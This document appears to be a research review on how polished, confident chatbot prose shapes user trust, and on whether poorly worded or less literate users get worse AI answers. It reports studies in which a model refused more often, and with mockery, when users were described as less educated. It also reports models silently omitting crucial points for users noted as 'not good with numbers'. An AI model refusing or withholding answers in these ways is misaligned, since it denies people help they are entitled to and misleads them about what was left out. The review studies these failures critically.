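Agreement was much more strongly associated with participants' views of the chatbot's abilities. For each standard deviation harder that participants rated a question for the chatbot, their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about 85% lower. Participants gave that rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just rejected the chatbot's answer. Checking also seemed to be a habit, since 82 of the 199 participants opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people wrote back to the chatbot or consulted another AI tool.

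In an earlier experiment, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated assistant that answered in either text or text with speech. People who also heard the answers rated the information as more accurate. Ratings also rose when the assistant called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only in one of the contexts tested. The study didn't measure whether people relied on the answers, and synthetic speech has changed a great deal since, so it is useful mostly as early evidence that delivery can affect judgments of accuracy.

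The layout of a page can also matter. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts, two true and two false. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum, with length and structure matched as closely as possible. Participants rated each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

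| Format | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 |

In a study by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, false claims gained about 0.4 points in credibility, or nearly half a standard deviation, when they appeared in a chatbot conversation instead of an article. They suggest that the fluency of AI messages may help explain this, but their results make that unlikely. The same false claims gained even more on a forum, where nobody expects polished prose, and an article is normally at least as polished as a chatbot's reply. Fluency should also have made the true claims more credible, but the format had no detectable effect on them.

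The formats differed in other ways that could account for the result. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the forum had voting controls and a username that suggested health expertise. The experiment also used only two false claims, so an oddity in either could have affected the averages. Participants were less sceptical of false claims in the chatbot format, but their average rating was still below the neutral midpoint of 3, meaning they leaned towards disbelief.

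### What people read into a machine

An assistant may seem sure of an answer partly because people expect machines to be sure. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, with 52 to 113 people each. In the first, participants watched a robot and another person decide which of two grainy images hid a faint striped pattern, and guessed how confident each had been, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times in the same way, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. In the second experiment, which used the fast, regular timing of a machine, the averages were 64 for the robot and 52 for the person.

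Observers again read more confidence into the machine when the researchers called it a computer algorithm, and when the task was to compare the populations of countries. They did not read significantly more confidence into it when the task was to categorise emotions. In the early experiments, the gap also shrank as people watched more choices, which suggests that seeing how a machine behaves can partly correct what people expect of it. In another experiment, participants who had already made a choice were more willing to accept contrary advice from an algorithm than from a person.

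The last experiment tested where the expectation comes from. Participants first saw one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both then got 65% right, but participants continued to read more confidence into the one that had started better. People seem to assume that an accurate agent is confident. If so, the reputation of AI as a whole could lead people to read more confidence into a particular assistant's answers than the wording expresses.

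Observers also took fast choices as confident ones, whether they were watching a person or a robot. An assistant can answer even an obscure medical question within seconds, so its speed, much like its fluency, could mislead users. However, Colombatto and Fleming showed participants choices, not written answers.

### The effect of having any answer at all

People seem to say "I don't know" much less often when they have AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments,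 some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
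| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants had to ask for the AI's answer in the first three experiments in the table and in experiment 3. In experiment 4 it appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same. Experiment 2 also measured confidence. Without money at stake, people who could consult the AI got 10% of questions right, while those who couldn't got 28% right. Yet average confidence was 76 out of 100 among those who could consult it and 30 among those who couldn't. Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for help with an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose to 17%.

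Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail, so an assistant's usual record could still have justified using its answer. Several newer models that the researchers tried answered most of these questions correctly much of the time. The large rise in confidence shows how badly people can misjudge an assistant on questions it handles poorly, even if consulting it was reasonable.

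These experiments also compare AI advice with no advice. Everyone who got advice received a plausible answer in ordinary assistant prose, and nobody received the same answer hedged, clumsily worded, or from another person. A stranger's one-word guess might also have discouraged some people from saying "I don't know".

Advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. The researchers removed a key step from each AI plan. In the second of two studies, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's plan or not, and seeing it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in their own planning. Across the two studies, people who chose to obtain the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed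 plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

This fits Nguyen's suggestion that people stop thinking about a subject once it feels clear. A long, orderly plan can feel complete, and a missing step is harder to notice than a false one because there is nothing on the page to question. But the studies didn't compare a polished plan with a rough one, so people might have stopped just as early with a rough plan that had the same gap.

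### When people resist a confident machine

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report what looks like the opposite of the confidence heuristic. Their 373 participants read short personal accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation and judged whether each was true. A supposed AI lie detector also rated each account on a slider from certain lie to certain truth. Participants learned that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time. The more confident the AI's verdict, the further participants' judgments were from it, especially when the AI judged an account to be a lie.

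Part of this pattern is arithmetic, so a larger distance from a confident verdict doesn't prove that confidence put people off. For example, a reader might start undecided at 50 on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), and always move halfway to the AI's rating. If the AI's rating is 46, the reader moves 2 points to 48 and ends up 2 points away from it. If the rating is 4, the reader moves 23 points to 27 and ends up 23 points away. The more confident rating leaves a larger gap but also moves the reader more, and the weight of advice is one-half in both cases.

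Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because the gap grew with confidence for verdicts of lying but not for verdicts of truth. On average, participants moved the AI's verdicts of lying 19 points towards truth, but its verdicts of truth only 5 points towards lying. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are honest, that calling someone a liar has social consequences, and that participants overrated their own ability to detect lies.

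The harm from this resistance is clearer. Given one true and one false account, the accurate AI would rank them correctly 90% of the time, but participants with its help did so only 76% of the time. With the poor AI, participants scored 57%, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 54%. Participants were right not to follow the AI's degree of confidence too closely, since the researchers had assigned it at random and a very confident verdict was no more likely to be correct. But they were wrong to overrule an AI that they knew was usually right.

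The AI in that experiment showed its confidence as a position on a slider, so the result may not carry over to confident prose. Still, it suggests that what an assistant says can matter more than how confidently it says it. A reader may resist a confident claim that her friend is lying but accept an equally confident claim that a painkiller is safe, partly because she hoped to hear the second. Yazan and colleagues also found underreliance, with participants often rejecting the chatbot's correct answers when they thought a question was too hard for it.

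Outside the laboratory, users question assistants fairly often. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from public collections of real conversations, and used a language model to classify the users' replies. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these, and carried on without visible objection in the rest.

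Confident wording didn't seem to stop users from challenging answers. After an answer that expressed strong certainty, users were about 8% more likely to dispute it relative to accepting it, and about as likely to ask for support as after other answers. The researchers controlled for topic, answer length and model, but they didn't choose which users received confident wording. An assistant may sound most certain on subjects where users have their own opinions, which would hide a real effect of confidence on users who know less.

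Assistants also appeal to outside authorities. Biswas and Lin detected phrases that invoked research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.3%. Their detector made mistakes, and after a small check they estimated that the phrases it found were genuine in closer to 21% of answers. A phrase like "research suggests" can make a claim sound authoritative without showing that anyone has checked it. Even so, these phrases went with slightly more questioning.

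The 28.7% figure is a poor measure of how many people doubt an answer. It leaves out users who read the answer and never wrote back, and it counts users as accepting an answer if they checked it elsewhere and moved on, or had a doubt they couldn't put into words. The average can also hide many conversations in which the user questions almost nothing, because questioning was unevenly spread. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers.

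### How much is left for fluency itself

To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to change only how well an answer reads and keep its content, length, expressed confidence and apparent author the same. The studies of machines described above varied other things.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, shortest answers | Expressed confidence | Almost nothing |
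| Steyvers and colleagues, all lengths | Length | Number of reasons given |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth | Emojis and some extra words |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Layout | Apparent author, pictures and buttons |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Human or machine label | Almost nothing, but there was no prose |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to AI advice | Whether people had an answer at all |

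None of these studies gives a figure for the effect of fluency alone. Two of the comparisons isolate a single factor, but those factors are expressed confidence and the machine label. In the first two experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, the label raised perceived confidence by about 8 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings measure how sure people thought the machine was, not whether they thought it was right.

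The experiments on legible type and rhyme separate ease of reading from content, but participants judged single sentences with little at stake. The closest to a well-established effect size is the 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations for repetition, which may partly reflect familiarity. If an assistant's prose had an effect that large, it would be about as large as the gap between the chatbot and the article for false health claims. The effect could be smaller, though, because a user deciding whether to take a pill has more reason to think than someone rating trivia.

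Even a well-controlled experiment could be hard to interpret. Suppose researchers gave half their participants the false paragraph about ibuprofen as the assistant wrote it, and the other half the same paragraph with broken grammar. If fewer people believed the ungrammatical version, the reason could be that polished writing is more persuasive, or that people used to polished assistants take bad grammar as a sign that something has gone wrong. A third version in plain, correct English would help to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing plain with polished prose also matters more to designers than comparing polished with ungrammatical prose, because they are unlikely to release an assistant that writes ungrammatically.

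The people in these studies were also mostly comfortable with the language they were reading. Steyvers and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, Colombatto and Fleming required fluent English, and two-thirds of Yazan and colleagues' participants had a university degree. The woman with the headache may respond to confident wording as they did, much more strongly, or hardly at all if she can't tell "should be safe" from "is safe".

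## Do people who express themselves poorly get worse answers?

AI assistants tend to give somewhat worse answers to people who express themselves poorly. Language models write less useful replies to clumsy requests, and they leave more out when the wording of a question or a stored note suggests that the user knows little. These differences are mostly small in tests of recent models, which used invented users and machine-written prompts. People probably lose more when they leave out a crucial fact and the assistant answers anyway.

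Worse answers matter even if less articulate users defer no more than anyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people each ask 1,000 questions and at first accept 80% of the answers, right or wrong. The assistant gets 10% of the first person's clear questions wrong and 20% of the second person's garbled ones. The first person accepts 80 wrong answers but catches half of them by asking follow-up questions, which leaves 40. The second accepts 160 and catches only a tenth, which leaves 144. If the assistant understood both people equally well, the second would still be left with 72 wrong answers, because she finds it harder to object.

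### Clumsy requests

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the effect of wording with FABLE, a collection of 190,911 English prompts. They had a language model translate requests that real users had typed to chatbots in Chinese, rendering each one in English with different degrees of skill. Each translation followed a profile that set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of five features, taken from a rubric for marking learners' essays. At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". All the requests were writing tasks, such as drafting an email, editing a text or inventing a story.

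The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. They gave the rating model a clean translation of the original request, so the ratings measured how well each answer did what the user wanted.

| Feature of the prompt | What it covers | Did answers mirror it? | Link with answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
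| Content | Relevant, well-developed ideas | Yes | Stronger |
| Organization | Order and coherence | Yes | Not estimated |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Yes | Weaker |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence structure | No | Weaker |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and capitals | No | Stronger |

Spelling and grammar mistakes in a request had little effect on what models wrote, but a poorly organized request with a narrow vocabulary tended to get an answer with the same faults. The evidence for the second finding is more limited because it comes from three fairly small models instead of all 34.

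When a prompt improved by one level on one feature, the answer's rating rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Ratings rose by about 0.21 points when the model was ten times larger, so a one-level improvement was equivalent to making the model roughly 1.5 to 4.6 times larger. If the effects add up, as the researchers' analysis assumes, the answer to a prompt at the bottom level on all four measured features would be rated 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the answer to a prompt at the top level on all four. That is a large gap on a five-point scale, although few people would write at the bottom level on every feature.

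Part of the gap probably comes from missing information, since a prompt with a low content level is vague by design and no assistant can fully recover what the user left out. The separate effects are also uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The rating model's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with human ratings. A machine's imitation of a Chinese speaker's English may also have little in common with what someone types during a panic attack or after a stroke.

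The spelling result bears on unearned authority because someone who misspells a request tends to get a slightly less useful answer, even though it is spelled as well as anyone else's. She can't tell from the answer's polish that a better-worded request would have got her a more useful one.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

An assistant may also answer differently because of information it has about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The questions stayed the same, so the experiment tested how models respond to a type of person, regardless of how that person writes.

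GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all got fewer of the misconception questions right when the description suggested little education or poor English than when they saw no description. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama, and small enough to be due to chance for GPT-4.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.61% when no description was given. The other two models refused no more often with the description than without it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A refusal doesn't mislead the user, but it withholds an answer the model would have given someone else. The researchers concede that some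 of their descriptions were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. The closest test is by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, who wrote many versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in the looser, less technical language of someone who knows little about health. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered essentially all of them without evasion. Two medically trained researchers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors.

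Answers to the less knowledgeable wording did leave out more useful content. They scored 0.117 points worse on a five-point scale of such losses, and all five models showed a gap in the same direction. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, so a user's choice of assistant mattered almost seven times as much as her wording. Casual phrasing alone made no measurable difference to this score, and four of the five models did better in Chinese than in English. The problems seem less serious here than in 2024, with small omissions instead of refusals and falsehoods, but Xu and colleagues asked nothing urgent or dangerous.

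Omissions can also come from an assistant's memory, the notes it saves about a user between conversations. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety, each with two or three points the user needed to know. In one test, every model had a note that the user was "not good with numbers" and found detailed health or money information overwhelming. Compared with irrelevant notes of similar length, that note raised the share of answers missing a crucial point by 7 to 12 percentage points in three models. The other two showed smaller rises that could be due to chance.

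Users can get this treatment without asking for it. In another test, a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms while chatting about something unrelated, such as a dinner menu. The models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of cases. Four of the five models then left out crucial points more often on other subjects, and they didn't tell the user in 75% to 94% of the answers with omissions. Part of the increase came from simply having had an earlier chat. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did clearly worse than it did after the same chat without the remark.

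Some of this simplification may be helpful, since a person who finds four paragraphs overwhelming may learn more from one if it keeps the warning. Not all models favour educated users. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a small medical model predicted drug side effects more accurately for personas with less education or unstable housing than for those with postgraduate degrees.

### From a poor question to a confident wrong answer

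A vague message can lead to a wrong answer even if the assistant treats everyone alike. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a short, often misspelled message and reveals the danger later. They ran each script once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

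One patient wrote that he was throwing up and might have food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and warning signs, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped his insulin because he wasn't eating, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. All three recognized the danger when the script revealed this, so they had the medical knowledge but hadn't asked for the information they needed to apply it.

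Another patient, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, typed "im foing to drink and sleep". One model took this to mean drinking water and recommended small sips. It advised him not to sleep off the pain, but did not mention alcohol. To correct the misreading, the man would have had to notice it and explain what he had meant.

These cases don't show that bad spelling caused the trouble, because Hua and colleagues didn't test well-written versions for comparison. In another script, the patient opened with just "chest hurt", and all three models began with emergency warnings and questions. The harmless explanation a patient offers may therefore matter more than how poorly the message is written. An articulate person can also suggest food poisoning and forget to mention diabetes, but may find it easier to add the missing facts later. Once the models had those facts, they were fairly cautious,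 correcting 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients announced.

Assistants often give no sign that they are short of information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. In 5.2% of cases, models given the full history indicated that they couldn't yet decide. With only 20% of the history, that figure rose to just 13.8%, and the range of diagnoses was no wider. Several of the researchers work for a company, Atman Labs, and they argue that models are not ready to assess patients without a doctor, so they have reason to choose striking examples. Even so, a model that goes ahead 86% of the time with a fifth of the history will often sound surer than it should.

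The woman on warfarin typed "on warfarin. head bad can i the other one, ibu". She might be asking whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin, or whether she can take it because paracetamol hasn't worked. She hasn't said whether she hit her head, which would matter a great deal because warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. An assistant might begin, "You have a headache and would like to know whether ibuprofen is a suitable alternative." That tidy sentence may misstate her question, and it doesn't show that an important fact is missing. Clarifying questions could help, but only if one asked whether she had hit her head.

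### What the Oxford trial lost between model and user

In a trial led by the University of Oxford, 1,298 people in the UK had to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios written by doctors, and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the results reported in *Medicine* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the trial.

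| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or deciding what to do. In identifying the condition, nearly all of the accuracy was lost in the exchange between the user and the model. The models themselves accounted for more of the errors in deciding what to do, since they chose wrongly 44% of the time even without a user. With a user, the error rate was at least 12 points higher.

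In the 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information back. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* also reports that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that answers often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

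According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models often named the right condition during the conversation, but the person's final decision didn't include it. Someone who had accepted that suggestion would have done better, so excessive deference can't account for all of the loss. Some of it came from relying on the model too little, or from failing to pick the right suggestion out of several.

The participants were members of the public working from a written scenario. People who must find words for their own pain could lose more, but they also know things about their symptoms that a volunteer playing a part can't look up. The trial doesn't show which matters more, and the three models it used are now old. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 still tended to give advice before they had the facts.

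### When a machine restates what someone meant

People who find typing hard may speak to an assistant instead, which adds another chance of error. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with eleven people with aphasia to design and test four AI tools for communication. One tool turned spoken memories into written summaries. A man told it, "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome." The software transcribed "to eat" as "Eid", the Muslim festival, and produced a summary in which he had gone to London for Eid celebrations and found them memorable.

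The man's sentence was rough enough that a listener might have checked what he meant. The summary was grammatical and plausible but false, and a stranger would have had no reason to check it. The man noticed the mistake because he knew why he had gone to London. He called the result "not good at all" and was much happier with a later version about sushi. A user who asks a medical question may never find out how the assistant interpreted it.

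Noticing a mistake is also easier than correcting it, because the correction has to pass through the same damaged speech and the same software as the original. The same man spent five minutes with another tool trying and failing to confirm one word. When a woman tried to check the word "olives", the software transcribed it as "always". She also repeated words when she was nervous, and the software transcribed the repetitions too. Mao and colleagues don't report how often the tools transcribed people's words wrongly, so these cases show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

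People with aphasia face something similar when another person talks for them. Researchers call this "speaking for", and Croteau and colleagues (2004) described it in six couples during interviews. One woman in the study by Mao and colleagues said people turn to her husband for answers, although she can speak if they wait. She also depends on him to explain her thoughts when she can't get them out, and she wanted a tool that would let her speak for herself. Listeners who accept her husband's fluent version over hers may give her what Fricker calls a credibility deficit.

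A good conversation partner makes it easy to correct a wrong guess. Another participant's husband helps her find words by asking "Do you mean chicken?", which she can answer by nodding or shaking her head. He has known her for years and can see whether she looks annoyed. An assistant that immediately replies with four paragraphs bases them all on an unconfirmed guess about what she meant, and she has to interrupt to correct it.

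Some people stop trying to make themselves understood. One man with aphasia said that after several failed attempts, he would give up or agree with the other person, even if that wasn't what he had meant. He was talking about conversations with people, but if he did the same with an assistant, an experimenter would record his agreement as reliance on the assistant, although he had never believed its answer.

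### Turning rough words into clear ones

Less articulate users may have the most to gain from a machine that writes well, and the participants with aphasia supply some of the best evidence for this. A man with severe aphasia described a visit in fragments about a statue of Mary, candles and praying. A tool turned the fragments into two clear sentences, and he said, "I was messing up, but they helped me organize it." Another man, who usually answers with single words, was delighted when a tool made whole sentences from his keywords. A woman who usually says little found that one tool encouraged her to talk more, and thought its summary was really good.

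Unlike an ordinary assistant, the tool that built sentences from keywords offered three versions and let the user choose or change them. This difference probably mattered, since participants gave that control as a reason for trusting the tool. The researchers also operated the software for them. Only eight people tried the tools, over two hours each. Mao and colleagues collected their opinions but didn't measure whether anyone communicated better in daily life.

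FABLE also supports the objection. A person who writes English with many mistakes can ask for an email and get one with almost none. It may be worse than the email a fluent writer would have got, but it could still be far better than anything she could have written alone. Zhou and colleagues compared users with one another, and a gap between two users can exist even if the assistant helps both.

An assistant could also help someone prepare to see a doctor. Hua and colleagues instructed their models to end with a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician, and the models did so in 10 of 12 conversations. One summary turned the vomiting patient's scattered messages into a clear account of his diabetes, missed insulin and strange breathing. A nurse could act on that far more quickly than on his messages, although nobody checked the summaries for accuracy or usefulness.

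The benefit is easiest to believe when the user already knows what the text should say, because she can then judge whether it is right, provided she can read it or hear it read aloud. When she asks a question because she doesn't know the answer, polished language doesn't help her check the answer, and the Oxford participants gained no measurable advantage from it. If the woman with the headache had asked the assistant to write a message to her pharmacist, it might have misunderstood her in the same way, but the pharmacist could have asked what she meant.

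## Is the effect stronger for people with low literacy or a second language?

It is still unclear whether fluent, confident prose sways people with low literacy or a second language more than it sways other readers. In the studies closest to this question, people who understand health information well trust chatbots about as much as other people do, or more. Two experiments found that a chatbot with a doctor's title gained more trust from less literate people, but that result concerns the title rather than the writing style. Most of these studies also included very few people who struggle to read, so they are weak evidence about that group.

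### Two opposite predictions

One argument for a stronger effect is that people who struggle to follow an assistant's reasons may rely more on how polished it sounds. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people who are willing and able to weigh an argument respond mainly to its quality, while others respond more to surface cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. The woman on warfarin may not be able to follow the reasons in the assistant's second paragraph, but she can still see that the reply is tidy, correctly spelled and free of doubt. If she judges the advice by those signs, as a better reader would judge it by its reasons, polish should increase her deference more than it increases a nurse's.

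The effect may be weaker for people who read with difficulty. Polished text can be slow work for them, so they get little of the feeling of ease that makes a statement seem true. Polish may even put them off if they know it mainly from official letters and contracts that have caused them trouble before.

A reader can also miss the signs of confidence or doubt. Suppose 60% of readers accept a wrong answer that a medicine "is safe", and changing this to "should be safe" cuts acceptance to 40% among those who notice the difference (invented figures). The change lowers acceptance by 20 points in a group where everyone notices, but by only six points, to 54%, in a group where three in ten do. Confident wording has a smaller effect on the second group, but its members are worse off because they accept more of the hedged wrong answers.

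Both mechanisms could operate in the same person. If weak readers rely more on surface cues but notice fewer of them, an experiment might find no difference between weak and strong readers, even though the two groups reached their judgments in different ways.

### Does low health literacy go with more trust?

Most of the relevant research is about *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. It bears mainly on the claim that less articulate people defer more regardless of wording.

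In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, fifteen short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, three each on chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. An AI tool wrote the replies. The researchers judged the advice accurate in ten and inaccurate in five, but no clinician checked them. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, and whether they would follow the advice or seek a second opinion.

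Participants told good advice from bad fairly well. Between 62% and 87% agreed that each accurate reply was accurate, while 11% to 36% agreed that each inaccurate reply was accurate. On average, participants trusted inaccurate advice two points less. The most convincing bad advice was that someone's headache and disturbed vision probably came from eye strain or dehydration.

Health literacy made no clear difference to trust. Participants rated their confidence in understanding health information on a five-level scale from "extremely not confident" to "extremely confident". Each step up went with 0.11 points less trust (95% confidence interval from 0.30 points less to 0.07 points more), which could easily be chance (p = 0.226). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. From the bottom of the scale to the top, trust could rise by 0.3 points or fall by as much as 1.2,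 which is more than half the effect of the advice being wrong.

Even that range depends on the assumption that trust changes by the same amount at every step. Only six of the 115 participants described themselves as not confident, so the result comes almost entirely from people who felt somewhat, very or extremely confident. The statistical model extends their pattern to people who are not confident. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure of literacy, since someone who often misreads medicine labels may not know it.

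In *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) tested the health literacy of 71 Clemson University students, who then spent up to 15 minutes asking a chatbot about blood pressure. The chatbot was really a researcher in another room choosing from prepared answers. Each extra point on the literacy test was associated with about twice the odds of trusting the chatbot (odds ratio 2.04), which is the difference between an 80% and an 89% chance of trusting it.

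This finding conflicts with the idea that less literate people are more trusting, but the evidence is weak. Only nine students didn't trust the chatbot, and with so few cases, a model with four predictors can easily produce a striking result by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 11% increase in the odds to a fourfold increase. University students also vary little in literacy, so even with stronger evidence, the study would mostly be comparing good readers with very good ones.

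*Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI* (Sönmez, 2026), a larger survey of 354 adults in Istanbul, found a similar pattern. People who rated their own health literacy higher had more favourable attitudes to AI in medicine, with a correlation of 0.51. They also trusted information from AI more. After adjustment for age, gender and education, a one standard deviation increase in health literacy was associated with a 0.39 standard deviation increase in trust.

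Sönmez suggests that health-literate people judge AI advice against what they already know. The survey can't show this, because no participant had to judge any AI advice. People who are comfortable with health information may simply be comfortable getting it from a machine. Careful judgment also wouldn't necessarily produce more trust, since someone who checks an assistant's answers will find its mistakes too.

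The results from Clemson and Istanbul are evidence against the claim that less literate people trust AI more. They don't show whether these people act on wrong answers more often, because how much people trust AI can differ from how much they rely on it.

### Does wording move less literate people more?

Denecke and Gabarron labelled eight of their fifteen replies confident and seven tentative, but participants found the chatbot about equally confident in both groups. The table averages the scores reported for each reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

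| Type of reply | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Wording changed ratings of the chatbot's confidence by about a tenth of a point, while inaccurate advice lowered them by more than a point. People may have judged how sure the chatbot was from how sensible its advice seemed. Or the tentative replies may not have sounded very tentative, which the researchers concede they didn't check. The study therefore can't show how a noticeable difference in expressed confidence would affect any group of readers.

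In the last two rows, people resisted bad advice more when it sounded sure, but the tone may not be the reason, because the replies also differed in what they advised. One confident reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which a reader can reject for its content. A fair comparison would need the same bad advice in both styles.

The effect of disclaimers is also hard to isolate. Depending on the reply, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after replies with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after replies without one. The 89% was for a reply that advised ignoring heartburn, but about three-quarters of participants thought that advice inaccurate, which could explain why they would ask someone else. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and everyone saw the fifteen replies in the same order, so participants may have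 become more critical or more tired as they went along.

Denecke and Gabarron didn't test whether tone or disclaimers affected people differently depending on their health literacy. They would have learned almost nothing from such a test, because only six participants were at the lower end. Their results apply only to general trust.

The Clemson experiment has a better comparison here because Biro and colleagues varied how hard the text was to read while keeping the information the same. Some students got answers written at or below an eighth-grade reading level, and others got technical answers at or above a twelfth-grade level. Technical language had no detectable effect on trust, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with technical language cutting the odds of trusting the chatbot by four-fifths or more than tripling them. Too few students distrusted the chatbot for the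 researchers to realistically find out whether plain language mattered more to those with lower literacy.

Their comparison also shows that different parts of polish can work against each other. Technical vocabulary should reduce trust if people trust what is easy to follow, but it should also increase trust by making the writer seem more expert. The students who got technical answers were more likely to improve by four or more questions on a test about blood pressure, so easier text isn't always better for learning, at least for people who can cope with the harder version.

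### Labels and titles

Researchers have tested whether cues other than prose affect some people more than others. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to compare labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The labels differed in eight respects, such as the app's accuracy and whether a regulator had approved it. For each of 16 pairs, participants chose which app they would trust more and which they would rather use. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of information added to the chance that people would choose an app.

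| Information on the label | Choice | Higher health literacy | Lower health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low accuracy | Trust | 22 | 11 |
| Regulatory approval | Trust | 25 | 14 |
| High instead of low accuracy | Use | 21 | 8 |
| Regulatory approval | Use | 20 | 6 |

Health literacy moderated the effect of the information about the app. Participants with lower health literacy gave less weight to both the app's record and its approval, which is a credential much like a diploma.

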